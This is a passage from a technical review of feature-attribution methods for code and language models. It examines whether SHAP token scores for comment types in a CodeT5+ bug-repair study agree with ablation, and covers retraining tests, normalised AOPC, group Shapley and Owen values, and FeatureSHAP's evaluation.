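A "how" comment can also prevent a repair, but the SHAP ranking leaves out such cases because it covers only correct outputs. For the same reason, it leaves out the 139 bugs that CodeT5+ repaired only without comments. In the example of the method that saves an answer, the comment mentioned catching exceptions to set in an event, and the model produced a wrong repair. When the researchers deleted that part of the comment, the model repaired the method correctly. This small ablation gives direct evidence of what the phrase did in that case.

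The paper's example of a helpful comment involves another type, "property". According to its "property" comment, a method makes sure a buffer is available, but the method created the buffer without storing it. CodeT5+ repaired the bug when it was trained and tested with comments, but not when it was trained and tested without them. The researchers think the "property" comment made the difference, though they didn't check by removing only that comment.

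### An earlier test of the scoring procedure

Liu and colleagues had already compared token scores with the effects of removing tokens. They studied models that repair, revise, translate and write code, and used gradient-based SHAP on three of them, including CodeT5+. They averaged the scores for each of five types of token: identifiers (names of variables, methods and so on), keywords, operators, separators and literals (fixed values such as numbers). Identifiers and keywords had the highest averages. The researchers concluded that the models recognise the grammar and structure of code.

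Because they used means, a type could not rank first merely by being common. They also left out two data sets with many comments or natural-language descriptions, where tokens were hard to assign to types, so we can't tell from their results how well the procedure works for comments.

They then replaced the lowest-scoring tokens in each input with placeholders. The table shows the results for CodeT5+ on short Java methods from Android code reviews.

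| Lowest-scoring tokens removed | Exact match |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% |
| 1 | 9.19% |
| 5 | 3% |
| more than 10 | 0% |

Removing the single token with the lowest score cut exact match by about 40%, so a low score did not mean that the model could do without the token. The researchers take this as a sign that the models are fragile and that their inputs depend on each other in complex ways. Exact match probably makes the drop larger, because if the removed token is a bracket that belongs in the correct output, the model has to restore it as well as make the requested change. The placeholder may also confuse a model that has never seen one in that position.

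The scores were still informative, because removing the five lowest-scoring tokens usually did less damage than removing five random tokens or the five highest-scoring ones. On the Android methods, removing random tokens and removing the highest-scoring ones both brought CodeT5+'s performance almost to zero, so that test didn't show whether the highest-scoring tokens mattered more than random ones. The difference was clearer on short bug fixes, where exact match stayed much higher after removing low-scoring or random tokens than after removing high-scoring ones.

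This is reasonable evidence that the procedure can pick out some of the tokens that matter most in an input. It is much weaker evidence for a ranking of categories, because Liu and colleagues removed a fixed number of tokens chosen by score, and never removed all the operators or all the keywords to test whether the category averages predicted the result.

They also found that 63% of the test methods in the set of short bug fixes, which Tufano and colleagues also built, closely resembled a method in the training data. Without these methods, the exact match of CodeT5+ fell from 18.44% to 14.75%. Vitale and colleagues removed duplicates from their own version of the data, but they don't report checking for near-duplicates. Any that remain would affect the models trained with and without comments alike, so they are unlikely to explain the benefit of comments. But they could change which repairs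 succeed, and therefore which cases SHAP explains.

### Removing the "how" comments

Vitale and colleagues ran one experiment that removed a whole comment type. They argued that developers may not want to write "how" comments because these go out of date whenever the implementation changes. So they deleted these comments from the training and test data, kept the other four types, and trained CodeT5+ again. This model produced exact matches 91% more often than the model trained and tested without any comments, which did so 3.26% of the time.

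| Comments in training and test data | Exact match of CodeT5+ |
|---|---|
| none | 3.26% |
| all except "how" | about 6.2% |
| all five types | 9.80% |

Without "how" comments, CodeT5+ lost about 55% of the gain from comments. This is good evidence that "how" comments gave the model something the other four types couldn't fully replace. It is also more direct evidence than the SHAP scores, since it is based on repaired bugs.

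But this result doesn't test the ranking, because the researchers removed only the "how" comments. Removing the "property" comments might have lowered exact match just as much, or more, since removal effects need not add up to the total gain. If exact match had stayed at 9.80%, that would have counted against the ranking, but a fall to 6.2% is consistent with "how" ranking first, second or even last.

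The experiment also measures the effect of retraining without "how" comments, while the SHAP scores describe a model trained on all five types. The retrained model could learn to get more out of the other four types, so deleting "how" comments from the original model's input might have hurt performance more. The paper reports this check only for CodeT5+, with no repeated training runs to show how much exact match varies by chance. The result also doesn't distinguish useful implementation details from details that give away the fix, since deleting the comments removes both.

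The researchers warn that SHAP only estimates the importance of single tokens, and that the true importance of comments and their types may differ from what they report. They take the drop after removing "how" comments as a sign that the values are reliable enough, but say that further tests with single types of comment are needed to confirm this. Those tests are warranted, but the researchers' confidence in the values is harder to justify, because removing one type of comment cannot show which of the five matters most.

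## How should category scores be checked against ablation?

To test a ranking of comment types, a researcher can remove each type in turn and count how many repairs the model loses. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query. But the result depends on how the researcher removes the text, and the output can change for reasons unrelated to the lost information.

### Inputs unlike the training data

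Most models have rarely or never seen text with pieces missing. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example. Suppose researchers train BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explain its predictions by replacing the word with a mask token. Every score depends on the model's output for a lone mask token. The training data contained no mask tokens, so this output depends more on the model's starting values and training settings than on anything it learned about words.

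The errors can also be biased in one direction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan, with the tumour still visible, changes the classifier's answer to "healthy". Someone reading this ablation naively would conclude that the classifier had used the irrelevant parts as evidence of a tumour.

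Researchers disagree about why strange inputs are a problem. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because information was missing or because the input looked strange. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model there is no ambiguity, because the researcher replaced part of the input and this changed the output. They object instead that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on strange inputs it also reflects chance effects of training.

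The reply is convincing if people will give the model such inputs. A company that plans to strip comments from its code needs to know the total loss, whatever the cause. But a researcher who wants to know whether the model uses the *content* of the comments has to separate the two causes.

The size of the problem depends on how the text is removed. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in five different ways. Accuracy fell least when they hid the tokens from the model's attention or replaced them with mask tokens. For BERT on short movie reviews, replacing embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than masking did. Filling the gaps with likely words from another language model often left accuracy more than 10 points below the best method, perhaps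 because fluent replacements add misleading information.

Removing a whole comment disrupts the input less than removing random words, because it leaves an ordinary uncommented method. This fits the small drop in performance that Vitale and colleagues found when they gave uncommented methods to models trained only on commented ones. But removing just one of their five comment types leaves a combination of comments that those models never saw in training.

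### Small losses and built-in agreement

Even if the model copes well with missing text, ablation can miss text it used when the remaining text is enough to produce the same answer. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions. The model gave the same answer as before in 64% of cases. For those answers, it may have ignored the question from the start, or it may have used the question originally and found enough clues in the passage and answer options once the question was deleted. Only further removals could show which explanation is right.

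Agreement between scores and ablation can also be misleading, because some attribution methods already work by deletion. Leave-one-out scores a token by deleting it, so an ablation test that deletes one token repeats the calculation that produced the score. SHAP with deletion also removes tokens, but it averages over many partial inputs.

Ju and colleagues show how much this matters by comparing three attribution methods on short movie reviews. Leave-one-out deletes words, Marg averages over replacement words that BERT suggests, and HEDGE replaces the text around a phrase with padding tokens. The table shows each method's scores on three tests, where higher is better.

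| Method | Test deletes important words | Test replaces important words | Test pads unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use such tests to compare attribution methods. That is good advice if researchers use only one kind of removal, but it goes too far for claims about removal itself. For example, deleting "how" comments directly tests the claim that deleting them would lose the most repairs. GradientExplainer, which Vitale and colleagues used, doesn't delete anything, so agreement between its scores and a deletion test would be real evidence.

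### Retraining measures something else

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of strange inputs by retraining. In their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), they replace the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall sharply. They train five networks for each setting because results vary between training runs.

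Retraining can make a large difference. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their network was 76.68% accurate. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced this to 0.5%, but networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Replacing the pixels had therefore removed much less useful information than the drop to 0.5% suggests. By this test, several popular methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, chose important pixels no better than chance.

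Like any test that involves retraining, ROAR doesn't show what the original network used, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. But they argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR reveals more about the data set than about a particular model. The test in which Vitale and colleagues retrained CodeT5+ without "how" comments has the same limitation.

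Retraining can also create new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *Hide&Seek* (2026) proves that when a system trains one part to select features and another to predict from them, the pattern of gaps can carry information between the two. Suppose the selector keeps the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The predictor can then read the label from the position of the gap, even if the words are useless. Removing "how" comments from every example avoids this problem, because the gap is the same everywhere.

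ROAR results can also improve without the explanation getting better. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed attribution maps without consulting the model or the data, so the processing could not add information about the model. It still often improved the ROAR results. They trace this to a bias in ROAR towards blurry maps.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

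Many researchers test token scores by removing tokens in order and plotting how the output falls. A steep early fall suggests that the highest-scoring tokens matter. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarises the plot in one number, the average drop in output over all the steps. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define two common measures this way:

- Comprehensiveness is the average drop when the highest-scoring tokens go first. Higher is better.
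- Sufficiency is the average drop when the lowest-scoring tokens go first. Lower is better, because the tokens that remain should be enough to preserve the output.

Hase and colleagues use a shorter version, keeping only the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens to measure sufficiency and removing the same shares to measure comprehensiveness.

Suppose a model adds up four inputs with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and all four are present. Removing them in that order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.75. The scores are perfect, yet no ordering can do better than 0.75 for this model. Edin and colleagues compare it with three other models that also output 1 for the full input:

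| Model | Best possible comprehensiveness | Best possible sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 if A or B is present, plus 0.3 if C or D is | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| 0.7 if A and B are present, plus 0.3 if C and D are | 0.925 | 0.65 |

The best possible results depend on how many inputs a model uses and how it combines them. The "or" model has low comprehensiveness because removing A changes nothing while B remains. For two trained models tested on short restaurant and business reviews, the average upper limits were about 0.3 and 0.8, so a result of 0.25 would be excellent for the first model but poor for the second.

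Edin and colleagues correct for this by placing each result between its limits:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

In a test of twelve small language models with eight attribution methods, normalising the results often changed which *model* seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but had much less effect on the ranking of *methods* within a model. On news articles, for example, the rank correlation between the raw and normalised comprehensiveness results was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. At least eleven published studies compare raw results across models, and those comparisons are now doubtful.

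Finding the limits for long texts takes many model runs. An approximate search took about ten minutes per text for BERT with 512 tokens, and some data sets needed a search 200 times as wide. Five categories can be removed in only 120 orders, which all use the same 32 combinations of categories, so a researcher can find the limits exactly by running the model on those 32 inputs.

Normalising doesn't fix strange inputs or redundancy. A good deletion curve for tokens doesn't validate a ranking of categories, because the highest-scoring tokens in each text can come from several categories.

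### Training models to handle missing text

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on text with missing tokens so that it is used to such text. For each training example, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets, and raised accuracy on text with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points.

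Training with gaps also made the explanations look worse. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the best sets of tokens a random search found had a comprehensiveness of 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for models trained with gaps. Part of the higher figure probably arose because the ordinary models weren't trained on text with gaps, although the two kinds of model may also rely on different tokens. An explanation of the retrained model may therefore not describe how the original behaves.

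Madsen and colleagues train their model, Steerling-8B, from the start to restore masked tokens, with the share of masked tokens ranging from none to all. The model therefore learns to treat the mask as "no information here". They compute scores by Integrated Gradients along a path from the mask to the actual token. Only the two ends of this path are familiar to the model, because the points in between are mixtures of embeddings, although they describe the whole path as familiar. Masking the tokens and running the model again avoids these mixtures.

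Even if a model was trained with masked tokens, its training may rarely have masked a whole category at once. If training masks half of all tokens independently, the chance of masking every token in a 20-token comment is about one in a million. Steerling-8B uses a different masking rate for each block of text, which helps if a comment roughly fills a block.

A simpler form of training would be enough for comment types. Researchers could drop each type from each training example with probability one half and shuffle the rest. All 32 combinations of types would then be equally common in training.

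Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, multiplies the model's raw output scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each. They fit the matrix and constants so that the prediction for an input with gaps matches the original prediction as often as possible. Across eight medical data sets, including two of exam questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did.

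MCal is harder to apply to a bug-fixing model. It requires the raw output scores, which commercial models may not provide, and its full matrix has 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The fitting also favors restoring the original answer even when the missing text was necessary, so it could hide some of the loss that the ablation was meant to measure.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) mentions training a substitute model on masked inputs as another option, but the substitute may not rely on the same text as the original model.

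### Setting up a fair check

Researchers should start by writing down a claim that an experiment could contradict, such as "Deleting the 'how' comments from this model's input loses more repairs than deleting any other type of comment." Saying only that "how" comments are the most important is too vague. The specific claim is about one trained model, so testing it doesn't require retraining.

The ablation should then match the scores in three ways.

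**The unit.** If a category's score includes its label, such as "how:", the researcher should delete the label as well as the text.

Exact match on the output includes the indirect influence through earlier output, which Walker and Ewetz point out that summed token scores miss. But it is all or nothing. If the model always picks the most likely token, a fall in a token's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't change the output, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 can ruin the repair because another token may now be more likely.

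It helps to record both exact match and the log probability of the original repair for each removal. If the scores predict the change in log probability but not the loss of repairs, the attribution may be fine and the mismatch may come from the choice of output to measure.

Removing comments cannot improve exact match on the successful repairs that Vitale and colleagues explained with SHAP, because it starts at 100%. On the whole test set, removing comments can raise or lower it. Researchers need to run the ablation on the successful repairs to compare it fairly with the SHAP scores, and on the whole test set to decide whether the comments are worth including.

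After making these choices, researchers can remove each category alone, then add each one alone to code without comments. If adding a category alone helps a lot but removing it alone does little harm, other categories can probably replace it.

A loss might still have more to do with a comment's length than its type. To check this, researchers can compare the removal of a 20-word "how" comment with the removal of random runs of 20 words from the other comments, averaged over several draws. They can also fill the gap in different ways:

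- Leaving the label "how:" with nothing after it tests whether the label alone makes a difference.
- An uninformative sentence of similar length keeps the layout of the input but removes the content.
- A "how" comment from an unrelated method tests the effect of wrong information, which may do more harm than a gap.

If deleting the comment and replacing it with an uninformative sentence cause similar losses, the losses probably come from removing the comment's content. If only deletion causes a large loss, the model is probably reacting to the change in layout.

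Researchers can check the effect of position by using five orders, each starting one type later than the last, so that every type appears in every position once. The model's training data must include shuffled comments.

To support a claim about bug-fixing models in general, researchers should repeat the test on several trained copies. Hooker and colleagues used five, and Hase and colleagues used ten. For a claim about a single model, repeating the test on the same copy adds nothing if the model always picks the most likely token, as in Vitale and colleagues' tests. A model that samples its answers needs several runs per input.

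### Running all 32 combinations

Five comment types can each be present or absent, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The test set has 11,637 bugs, so a complete experiment takes

32 × 11,637 = 372,384 runs

Running all 32 combinations would take about ten hours at ten repairs a second. Removing each comment type alone, adding each type alone, and testing the full and uncommented inputs already requires 12 of them, so the complete design needs less than three times as many runs. For five trained copies, it would take about 1.9 million runs.

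In return, researchers get exact group Shapley values for the five types, with the code always present. For each type, they compare exact match with and without it for all 16 combinations of the other four:

| Other types present | Number of comparisons | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/30 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/20 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 |

The five values add up to the total gain from comments. For the copy of CodeT5+ trained with comments, this is 9.80 − 2.78 = 7.02 percentage points. The calculation does not sample combinations, so the only uncertainty comes from the choice of bugs and the training of the model.

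The same runs show which types depend on each other, since they provide every term in the interaction formula. For two types A and B, a simple measure at the full input is

interaction = v(all) − v(without A) − v(without B) + v(without both)

where v is exact match. A negative result means that removing both loses more than the two separate losses combined, a sign that each can partly replace the other.

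The group values also help explain why token sums and removal losses disagree. If the group values agree with the losses but the token sums don't, the problem is probably in the token scores or in adding them up. If the token sums agree with the group values but not with the losses, the scores may divide the credit correctly and still predict the effect of removal poorly. All three should use the same output measure. Even then, some difference can remain, because token-level SHAP also considers inputs with parts of the code missing.

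### An invented example

The shares and losses in this example are invented. Suppose a model repairs 9.8% of the 11,637 bugs when all five comment types are present, and removing one type at a time gives these results:

| Comment type | Token-sum share | Exact match lost (points) | Rank by share | Rank by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| how | 0.32 | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| why | 0.20 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 |
| property | 0.18 | 2.1 | 3 | 1 |
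| usage | 0.16 | 0.4 | 4 | 5 |
| what | 0.14 | 0.6 | 5 | 4 |

The differences between the ranks are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 8. The Spearman rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 8) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.6

Despite a correlation of 0.6, the scores put the wrong type first. Going by the scores, a team that could keep only one type would choose "how", although removing "property" comments causes more than twice the loss. The ordinary correlation between the shares and the losses is only 0.14, because the type with the largest loss has a below-average share.

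Suppose exact match falls to 7.5% when the researchers remove "usage" and "what" together. That is a loss of 2.3 points, while the separate losses of 0.4 and 0.6 add up to 1.0, so the interaction is −1.3. These types have the two lowest shares and the two smallest individual losses, yet removing both lowers exact match more than removing "property" does. Removing one type at a time would not show this.

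### Testing the differences

The 1.0-point loss for "how" is a net loss of 116 repairs. Suppose that without "how" comments the model fails on 216 bugs it had repaired with them, but repairs 100 it had previously failed on. McNemar's test, which Vitale and colleagues also used, uses only these 316 bugs. If the comments made no difference, we would expect about 158 in each direction, give or take 9. A split of 216 to 100 is far outside that range.

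This paired test is much more sensitive than treating the two results as separate surveys, because the standard error of the loss here is about 0.15 points when paired and 0.38 when unpaired. With so many bugs, even unimportant differences can be statistically significant, so researchers should also report how large the difference is. The odds ratio here is 216 ÷ 100 = 2.16, which is small on the scale Vitale and colleagues use.

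A significant loss from removing each type doesn't establish their order. To compare "how" with "why", the researcher has to directly compare the repairs made without each. Suppose the model repairs 200 bugs under only one of the two removals. The difference of 0.1 points then has a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.34, so either type could rank higher. With the same number of disagreements, the 0.2-point difference between "what" and "usage" is also uncertain. Swapping either pair changes the rank correlation to 0.5 or 0.7. Five types form ten pairs, so the tests also need a correction for multiple comparisons.

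A bootstrap shows how much the whole ranking could vary. The researcher draws 11,637 bugs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the losses, ranks and correlation. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each quantity. All 32 results for a bug have to stay together in each draw to keep the comparison paired. If many bugs come from the same software project, drawing whole projects is safer. Hase and colleagues redrew both the test cases and the trained models, 100,000 times, so their intervals covered both sources of variation.

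Even if the losses are measured perfectly, five ranks are very little data. Five categories can be ordered in 120 ways, so a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the order of the losses exactly and a 21 in 120 chance (17.5%) of reaching a correlation of 0.6 or more. It also puts the right category first one time in five. The correlation in the invented example is therefore weak evidence that the scores work, and testing more bugs wouldn't change that.

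Individual repairs provide much more evidence. For each successful repair, the researcher can note which comment type has the highest share, then check whether the repair fails without it. Suppose removing "how" comments ruins 30% of the repairs in which they have the highest share and 10% of the others. Then the scores help predict which repairs depend on those comments. If both figures are 19%, the scores don't help with this, even if the overall ranking matches.

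### Interpreting the comparison

A category's score and its loss under ablation can each be high or low relative to other categories, so they can match or conflict in four ways. Each of these has more than one explanation. A loss counts as high only if its interval is clearly above those of the low losses.

| Result | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High score, small loss | Other text carries the same information; many small or noisy token scores add up; or the probabilities fall without changing the repair | Add the category alone, remove it together with its likeliest substitute, and check the log probability |
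| Low score, large loss | The category is short but other text depends on it; it affects only a few decisive output tokens; or the model reacts badly to the gap | Fill the gap with an uninformative sentence, then score only the output tokens that differ from the buggy code |
| High score, large loss | The model relies on the content; or the category's length, label or position affects both results | Remove random text of the same length, replace the content but keep the label, and shuffle the order; for a general claim, repeat with new seeds |
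| Low score, small loss | The model makes little use of the category; another category can replace it; or it matters for only a few bugs | Add it alone, remove it in pairs with the others, and examine the bugs whose repairs change |

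## Do methods that score whole groups from the start do better?

Scoring whole categories takes far fewer model runs than scoring tokens, and a category no longer scores higher just for being long. Scoring sentences and phrases has also worked better than scoring tokens in some deletion tests. But the scores depend on how the researcher divides the input, and there is still no good evidence that they rank categories of code correctly.

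### Computing group scores

A program can compute group Shapley values in four steps:

1. Assign every token to exactly one of G groups, and choose what stands in for a missing group.
2. Run the model on every combination of groups and store each result as v.
3. For each group, subtract v without the group from v with it, for every combination T of the other groups.
4. Average these differences, giving each the weight |T|! (G − |T| − 1)! ÷ G!, where |T| is the number of groups in T.

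This is the token formula with groups in place of tokens. It takes 2ᴳ model runs for G groups, however many tokens each group contains. That means 32 runs for five groups, 4,096 for 12 and more than a million for 20. Jullum and colleagues calculate that replacing 50 features with five groups reduces the number of terms in the sum by a factor of more than 10¹³.

Suppose a bug fixer's input is a comment, a method name and the method's body. The name adds 0.20 to the output on its own, and the body adds 0.09. The comment and the body together add another 0.36, but only if the comment is complete. The group values are 0.27 for the body, 0.20 for the name and 0.18 for the comment.

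Now suppose another researcher treats the two halves of the comment as separate categories:

| Part of the input | Comment as one group | Comment split in two |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Name | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Comment | 0.18 | 0.24 (0.12 for each half) |

The model and the text are the same, but the body's score has fallen by 0.06 and the comment has moved from last place to first. Shapley's formula now divides the 0.36 among three groups instead of two.

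The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, avoids this if the halves remain members of one larger group. It uses only the orders in which a group's members join consecutively, so their scores add up to the group's Shapley value. Here each half of the comment gets 0.09, and the body keeps its 0.27.

Owen values therefore let a researcher colour single tokens in a heatmap without changing the category totals. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, each of the comment's four tokens gets 0.075 instead of 0.12, so they add up to the group value of 0.30. But exact Owen values take a lot of computation for long groups. A 20-token comment in an input with five groups needs 2⁴ × 2²⁰ combinations, about 17 million, so software has to estimate the values by sampling. The SHAP library's partition explainer also computes Owen values, but its groups don't necessarily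 match a researcher's categories.

### Sentences instead of tokens

In 2021, Zafar and colleagues compared sentence scores with token scores for four small language models on three data sets. In the retraining test described earlier, sentence rankings agreed better than token rankings in 8 of the 12 cases, all except the four on Wikipedia data. The researchers also compared each trained model with a copy that had random weights in its final layers. Lower agreement is better in this test, and sentence scores agreed less than token scores in 10 of the 12 cases. Part of the difference comes from having fewer sentences than tokens to rank.

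Zafar and colleagues also asked people to classify texts with the top-scoring parts highlighted. For movie reviews, people were right 87% of the time without highlights, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted tokens. For Wikipedia articles, the figures were 62%, 65% and 61%, and the differences were not statistically significant. People did better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted tokens, but there is little evidence that highlighting helped.

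ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also scores sentences. It fits a linear formula to the effects of random deletions, with a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero. The penalty reflects the assumption that a response depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of runs low. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of removals well.

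Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *TokenShapley* that sentences are too coarse for someone who wants the source of a single number or name. Their method scores tokens, and on two data sets it found the right source 11% to 23% more accurately than earlier methods. But it did much worse than ContextCite in Trinh's tests, probably because it searches for similar passages without deleting anything from the language model's prompt. So it can find text that matches the answer even if the model didn't need that text.

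*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that scores sentences first, divides only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, and then scores those pieces. The scores can come from leave-one-out, from C-LIME, a version of LIME that deletes only a few units at a time, or from L-SHAP, a version of SHAP that varies only the units near the one it is scoring.

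To test these scores, the researchers deleted the top-scoring text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how far the output moved from the original. The table shows some of the results. Higher numbers are better, but the rows use different scales.

| Model and task | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | SHAP's partition explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, questions about a passage | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |
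| Llama 3 8B, news summaries | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| DistilBART, one-sentence summaries | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Flan-UL2, news summaries | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |

MExGen beat the partition explainer in seven of eight comparisons, all except Flan-UL2 on news summaries. It also did better than asking DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, to rank the parts of its own input, although the difference on news summaries was small (14.1 against 13.5).

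The leave-one-out version of MExGen performed nearly as well as the other two, so most of the improvement probably comes from the choice of units rather than from averaging over many partial inputs. The test also favours leave-one-out, because both the test and the method delete a little text from an almost complete input.

Scoring text from coarse to fine can miss repeated information. If two sentences state the same fact, leave-one-out gives both a low score, so MExGen never scores the smaller units within them.

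### FeatureSHAP

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FeatureSHAP, which scores segments of prompts and code. The journal version (2026) added a comparison with token scores, a test of how the method divides prompts, and a study of the resources it uses. Vitale and Scalabrino, who worked on FeatureSHAP, also worked on the study of code comments.

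FeatureSHAP has three parts:

- The splitter divides the input into segments. For written instructions, GPT-4.1-mini marks the segments, which must join up to give the exact original text. For code, a parser separates the method's first line and each top-level statement.
- The modifier deletes segments.
- The comparator rates how similar the new output is to the original, from 0 to 1. For code it uses CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax and the flow of data. For text it uses BERTScore, which compares meaning.

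The splitter doesn't always divide a prompt the same way. In ten runs per prompt, it produced its most common division 86% of the time on average, but only 20% for the least stable prompt. Its divisions were closer to a person's than those made by cutting at full stops.

The researchers tested FeatureSHAP on two tasks, writing Python functions from descriptions and summarising Python functions. They used GPT-4.1-nano and the 3, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. They inserted an irrelevant segment into each input, either a nonsense sentence (such as one about zebras navigating caves) or a segment from another input. They kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same, and left out inputs with more than 12 segments.

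The scores for each input add up to 1, and the irrelevant segment should score close to 0. The table shows its average score. For comparison, the researchers added up token scores from TokenSHAP, and in the harder test they also asked GPT-5-mini to score the segments from the prompt and output alone.

| Task and model | Nonsense: FeatureSHAP | Nonsense: TokenSHAP sum | Other input: FeatureSHAP | Other input: TokenSHAP sum | Other input: GPT-5-mini |
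|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, Qwen 3B | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0.009 | 0.067 | 0.028 |
| Writing, Qwen 7B | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.096 | 0.022 |
| Writing, Qwen 32B | 0.010 | 0.054 | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.025 |
| Writing, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.014 |
| Summarising, Qwen 3B | 0.049 | 0.070 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.025 |
| Summarising, Qwen 7B | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.026 |
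| Summarising, Qwen 32B | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.022 |
| Summarising, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.031 |

Random scoring gave the irrelevant segment between 0.146 and 0.194. FeatureSHAP did better than both random scoring and TokenSHAP in every case, and its median score for the irrelevant segment was always 0.

### Why the noise test was easy to pass

FeatureSHAP uses the calculation from *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), which scores a unit by taking the average similarity of the outputs from runs that include it and subtracting the average from runs that omit it. The user sets a sampling ratio, and at a ratio of 0 the software makes only the runs that leave out a single unit. FeatureSHAP's tests used this setting, so they ranked the segments exactly as leave-one-out would.

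At this setting, the researchers' filter almost guarantees a good result. They kept only cases where the original input gives the identical output to the input with the irrelevant segment added. Leaving out that segment restores the original input, so the similarity is 1, the maximum, and the segment must have the lowest score or tie for it. The small averages above zero could come from ties, or from a model that answers the same input differently on different runs.

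TokenSHAP doesn't have this advantage. It deletes the irrelevant sentence one token at a time, and the filter doesn't show how the model responds to the fragments. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that scoring groups is better than adding up token scores.

Vitale and colleagues also say that they limited inputs to 12 segments to compute exact Shapley values from all combinations. This doesn't fit a sampling ratio of 0, or the average of seven partial prompts per explanation that they report for writing code. If the noise scores did come from all combinations, zero would not always be correct, because a segment can be harmless in the full prompt and still matter when other segments are missing.

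Suppose a prompt about handling strings also contains a stray segment, "implement binary search". The model ignores this segment when the real instruction is present, so the similarity is 1 with or without it. Given only the stray segment, the model writes a binary search and the similarity is 0.1, compared with 0.3 for an empty prompt. The segment's exact Shapley value is half of (0.1 − 0.3), or −0.1, so a method that gave it zero would be wrong.

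(TokenSHAP's formula doesn't yield Shapley values even with all combinations, because it takes plain averages. These produce the Banzhaf value, which weights every combination equally.)

GPT-5-mini's results are another reason for doubt. It never ran the model it was explaining, yet it gave the irrelevant text a lower average score than FeatureSHAP did in three of the eight cases. A method can evidently pass this test by picking out text that looks out of place. Vitale and colleagues accept that a low score for irrelevant text is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. The test also covers only cases where the model was insensitive to the added text. With GPT-4.1-nano and segments from other prompts, only 54 of about 1,000 code-writing prompts met this condition.

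The researchers then surveyed 37 people from their academic network, including 18 doctoral students and seven people in industry. Each rated FeatureSHAP's explanations of six outputs. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. But the faithfulness question asked whether the highlighted parts were the most important ones behind the output, which participants could not know, so their answers measure plausibility. One participant worried that they might accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well and overlook the others.

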